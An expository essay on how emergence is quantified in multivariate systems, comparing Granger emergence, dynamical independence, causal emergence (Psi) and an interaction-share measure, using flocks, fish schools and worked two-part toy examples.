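A flock's centre of mass is the average of the birds' positions, so recording every bird's position also records the centre. Barnett and Seth concluded from this, in their paper on dynamical independence (a 2021 preprint published in 2023), that a whole computed from its parts in this way cannot be Granger-autonomous from them, which undermines Seth's earlier measure.

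### The supervenience objection

The argument has four steps:

1. At every moment the macro variable is a function of the parts, as an average or a total is.
2. The parts' full past therefore contains the macro variable's full past.
3. A forecast that already makes the best use of the parts' past cannot improve by adding information which that past contains.
4. Granger autonomy is the size of this improvement, so it is zero.

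Barnett and Seth require less than the first step, only that the macro variable's past add nothing to a forecast of that variable that already uses the parts' past. They call this supervenience, after the philosophical term for a whole that cannot differ unless its parts differ. In their notation, the quantity that measures autonomy must be zero. A positive value counted towards emergence in 2010, but here it means the variable is not a macro variable of those parts.

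Downward causation disappears for the same reason. As in the four-bird example, the centre helps to forecast a bird only if the forecast leaves out the other birds.

With autonomy at zero, the product version of Granger emergence is zero for every whole of this kind. The sum version reduces to its other term, the influence of the parts on the whole.

### Two parts and their sum

A small example calculation, not taken from Barnett and Seth, uses two parts, A and B, that never affect each other. At each step, each part keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds its own noise of variance 1. The whole, M, is their sum.

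Suppose A keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, B keeps 0.1, and M is now 10. The best forecast of the next M is 9 if A accounts for all of the 10, and 1 if B does. The split can be only partly inferred from M's past, so including the parts' past improves the forecast. If both parts keep 0.9, the forecast is 9 however the 10 is divided, and the parts' past doesn't improve it.

To get exact numbers for the unequal case, one can combine the equations for A and B into one for M alone:

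M(t) = M(t−1) − 0.09·M(t−2) + u(t)

Here u(t) combines the new noise with the noise from the previous step. It has variance 2.82 and a covariance of −1 with its previous value. The residual variance s of the best forecast from M's past satisfies s + 1/s = 2.82, which gives s = 2.40. A forecast from the parts' past leaves only the two new noises, whose total variance is 2.

| | Fractions 0.9 and 0.1 | Both fractions 0.9 |
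|---|---|---|
| Residual variance, M's past only | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Residual variance, parts' past only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Residual variance, both pasts | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Granger causality from parts to whole | 0.18 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy from parts to whole | 0.09 | 0 |
| Granger autonomy of the whole | 0 | 0 |

The sum version of Granger emergence, in Barnett and Seth's information units, is 0.09 for the first system and 0 for the second. The first system scores higher even though the past of its whole predicts the whole's future less well than in the second system. This ranking is wrong if an emergent whole is supposed to have a life of its own.

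### Why the 2010 measure could still be positive

The explanation in Barnett and Seth's footnote, that a linear model misses part of the dynamics, fits the earlier example in which the whole was the square of its part. It doesn't fit a centre of mass, which is a linear function of the birds' positions. A linear regression reproduces the centre's past exactly if it includes every bird with as many lags as the centre. A positive score for a centre must therefore have another cause, such as missing birds, fewer lags for the birds, transformed data or imprecise measurement.

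Imprecise measurement is the most common of these in practice. Suppose an observer of the two-part system records M exactly but records A and B with random errors. The fractions are again 0.9 and 0.1, and the regressions use all lags.

| Variance of the measurement error | Autonomy | Granger causality from parts | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
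| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.49 |

The system is the same in every row. Worse instruments make the whole look more autonomous, and of the four cases, the product is highest when the instruments are moderately bad.

One can defend such scores as a fair description of what an observer knows. Barnett and Seth write that the apparent autonomy of a macro process is "in the eye of a beholder blind to the micro-level dynamics". *Greater than the parts* defends a related theory similarly. It follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in treating probabilities as representing incomplete knowledge, so we should expect a different description of a system to give a different answer.

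The defence is coherent, but it makes the score depend on the recording as well as the brain. Two laboratories with different electrodes could assign different Granger emergence to the same brain, and neither would be wrong. The defence also departs from Bedau, who denied that weak emergence comes from ignorance. Since nobody records every neuron, brain data would seldom produce the exact zero described in the supervenience objection, and a positive score could simply reflect how much the recording missed.

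### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth's replacement keeps one term of Granger emergence and reverses its sign. A macro variable is dynamically independent if the transfer entropy from the parts to the whole is zero, meaning that the parts' past does not improve a forecast that already uses the variable's own past. Any nonzero transfer entropy measures the variable's dynamical dependence. If the system has an environment, the forecasts with and without the parts' past both include the environment's past.

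The sum of two parts that each keep 0.9 of their previous value fully meets the criterion of dynamical independence, although its Granger emergence is zero in both versions. If the parts keep 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the sum has a dynamical dependence of 0.09, so it falls short of the criterion. Seth had included the influence of the parts to make sure that the whole was related to them, which Barnett and Seth call an ad hoc device. In their account, supervenience already guarantees this relation, so they can treat any remaining influence of the parts as a departure from independence.

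Their intuitive example is a galaxy. Under Newton's laws, the average position and total momentum of its stars perfectly predict the future values of those two quantities, without any knowledge of individual stars. An arbitrary summary of the stars would almost certainly lack this property.

Seth's measure scores a macro variable the researcher has already chosen. Barnett and Seth instead search for the variables with the least dynamical dependence. For a linear system, the candidates at a given scale are all the ways of reducing the parts to a given number of weighted sums. The search starts from a random candidate, changes it slightly, keeps the change if dependence does not rise, and repeats.

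Barnett and Seth demonstrated this on a simulated system of nine variables in three groups, with only two links between groups. They ran the search 100 times at each scale from one to eight dimensions. They found perfect independence at only two scales, for variables 1 and 2 and for variables 1 to 6, the only sets that receive no influence from the rest. Many runs stopped at a candidate that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and they treat these candidates as further information about the system's structure. The method could handle about 20 variables in under a day on a workstation, or about 100 with a shortcut.

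Barnett and Seth show that a typical linear system with one lag should have perfectly independent variables at every scale, whereas one with several lags should have none. They therefore look instead for the least dependent variables at each scale.

Independence alone is also weak evidence that a variable is interesting. In the two-part system with fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, a search for independent weighted sums would return A by itself and B by itself. If both fractions are 0.9, every weighted sum is independent, including A minus B and 3A plus 7B, so independence doesn't distinguish the total from the other sums.

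An independent variable also doesn't have to predict itself. Barnett and Seth give the example of a two-part system in which the second part is pure noise that feeds into the first. If the macro variable is the second part, nothing in the past helps to forecast it. The parts' past therefore adds nothing, and the variable is dynamically independent even though it is completely random. Barnett and Seth avoid calling such variables autonomous, because autonomy also implies self-determination. They still consider the result useful, since a researcher who finds pure noise inside a system can separate it from the rest. But dynamical independence captures only half of what Seth wanted from autonomy, because a whole can be free of its parts' influence without having any lawful behaviour of its own.

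### Unique information and causal emergence

*Reconciling emergences*, which Seth co-wrote, makes a different objection to the autonomy condition. When the whole's past improves a forecast that already uses the parts, the improvement can come from unique information, which the whole's past provides by itself and the parts do not, or from synergistic information, which is available only from the whole's past and the parts together. Granger autonomy adds up both kinds of information, so a variable can meet the condition even if its own past, taken alone, gives no information about its future.

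A lamp controlled by a coin illustrates the problem. At each step, heads flips the lamp's state and tails leaves it unchanged. An observer who sees only the lamp's history or only the tosses cannot predict the lamp's next state better than chance, but one who sees both can predict it with certainty. With the coin as the parts, the lamp has one bit of autonomy and one bit of dependence, the maximum for an on-off variable. It would count as strongly Granger-emergent, although its own history alone is useless for predicting it. A whole that is a function of its parts has zero autonomy, so this cannot happen to it, and the two objections therefore apply to different wholes.

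The alternative in *Reconciling emergences* is causal emergence. A whole is causally emergent if its present state gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts gives it either.

In the paper's simplest example, each part is 0 or 1, and the parts change at random except that the parity of the number of 1s (whether it is even or odd) usually stays the same. No single part helps to predict anything, but the current parity helps to predict the next. Because the parity is a function of the parts, its Granger autonomy is zero. It is still causally emergent under the paper's theory, which compares the whole with each part separately, whereas Barnett and Seth compare it with all the parts together. Comparing the whole with each part separately also allows for downward causation. If the parity of all the parts determines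 the next state of one of them, the whole predicts that state and no single part does. Barnett and Seth would find no downward causation there, because all the parts together predict that state equally well.

Measuring unique information requires partial information decomposition, which splits information into unique, redundant and synergistic components. *Reconciling emergences* offers a more practical measure, Ψ, which was used in the later flocking results. Ψ is the information the whole provides about its own future, minus the information each part provides about that future. A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive. The test also requires a whole that supervenes on the recorded parts. Otherwise any series that predicts itself could pass, even one unrelated to the system. When the researchers studied a macaque reaching for objects, they therefore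 used the wrist position that a decoder computed from the signals of 64 electrodes, because those signals could not fully determine the actual position. They found a Ψ of 1.275 over eight milliseconds.

Barnett and Seth reply that researchers do not agree on a formula for the decomposition, and that the existing candidates are mostly impractical for large systems. Unlike dynamical independence, many also give different answers when someone changes only the units or coordinates. They also find it unclear how well simple substitutes such as Ψ reflect the theory. *Greater than the parts* answers the point about coordinates by arguing that a theory about parts and wholes should give a different result if someone divides the system into different parts.

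*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* addresses one problem with Ψ. If ten fish all carry the same information about the school's future, Ψ subtracts it ten times. The paper adds the excess back in stages. For real schools of ten fish, the first correction raised the average Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98. For simulated birds with no separation rule, which circle in a tight group, it raised Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. With the full correction, this rigid flock scored higher than the loose flock that had ranked first under the original formula. The correction makes false negatives less likely, but the ranking of flocks depends on the estimator.

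Researchers have also used synergy as a measure on its own. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated 100 birds that each infer a heading from their neighbours' headings. A predator appeared twice at random places, once before a large flock had formed and once after. Averaged over all pairs of birds, the synergistic information about the predator's location was significant only the second time, while single birds gave essentially no information about it. The study measured what pairs of birds reveal about something outside the flock, not whether the flock predicts itself, and it did not calculate Granger emergence, dynamical independence or Ψ.

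### Wholes whose parts do not interact

The two-part system also passes the Ψ test when both fractions are 0.9, even though A and B are independent. The sum gives 0.83 nats of information about its own next value and each part gives 0.26 nats about that value, so Ψ is 0.31.

The random walkers from the previous section don't have to interact either. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* connects neighbouring walkers in a chain with springs, but the centre of mass still passes the test when the spring strength is zero. In a large group without springs, the centre also qualifies as causally decoupled, meaning that it predicts itself without predicting any individual walker. Adding weak springs lowers Ψ because each walker then provides more information about the centre. The centre still predicts itself exactly as well as before, since the springs' forces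 cancel in the average.

The walkers' past never improves the forecast of the centre, so the centre is also dynamically independent at every spring strength. Neither Ψ nor dynamical independence shows whether interaction produced the centre's behaviour, which many people would expect a measure of emergence to show.

Couture (2026), in *Telling coordination from coincidence*, proposes to measure the contribution of interaction directly by comparing a group with a "no-interaction twin", a model with the same members and outside influences but no effects of one member on another. The interaction share is the fraction of the twin's forecast error that disappears when the forecast uses the real group's behaviour. This share is zero for the walkers' centre of mass at every spring strength, and a computer-checked proof extends the result to any pairwise forces that obey Newton's third law. It would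 also be zero in the two-part system, because the parts don't interact.

Couture tested the share on 17 recordings of fish schools. The group variable was the degree to which the fish swam in the same direction. The share was between 0.54 and 0.91 for the real schools, and between −0.10 and 0.07 for artificial groups made by shifting each fish's record in time so that the fish had never met. In an experiment with zebrafish, which depend on sight to follow one another, the share for groups of three was 0.089 in the light and 0.001 in the dark.

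The interaction share differs from the measures of Seth, Barnett and Rosas in what it quantifies, but it can also mislead. Couture shows that, with linear forecasts, an unrecorded common influence can produce the same share as real interaction, much as a hidden variable made X appear to drive Y.
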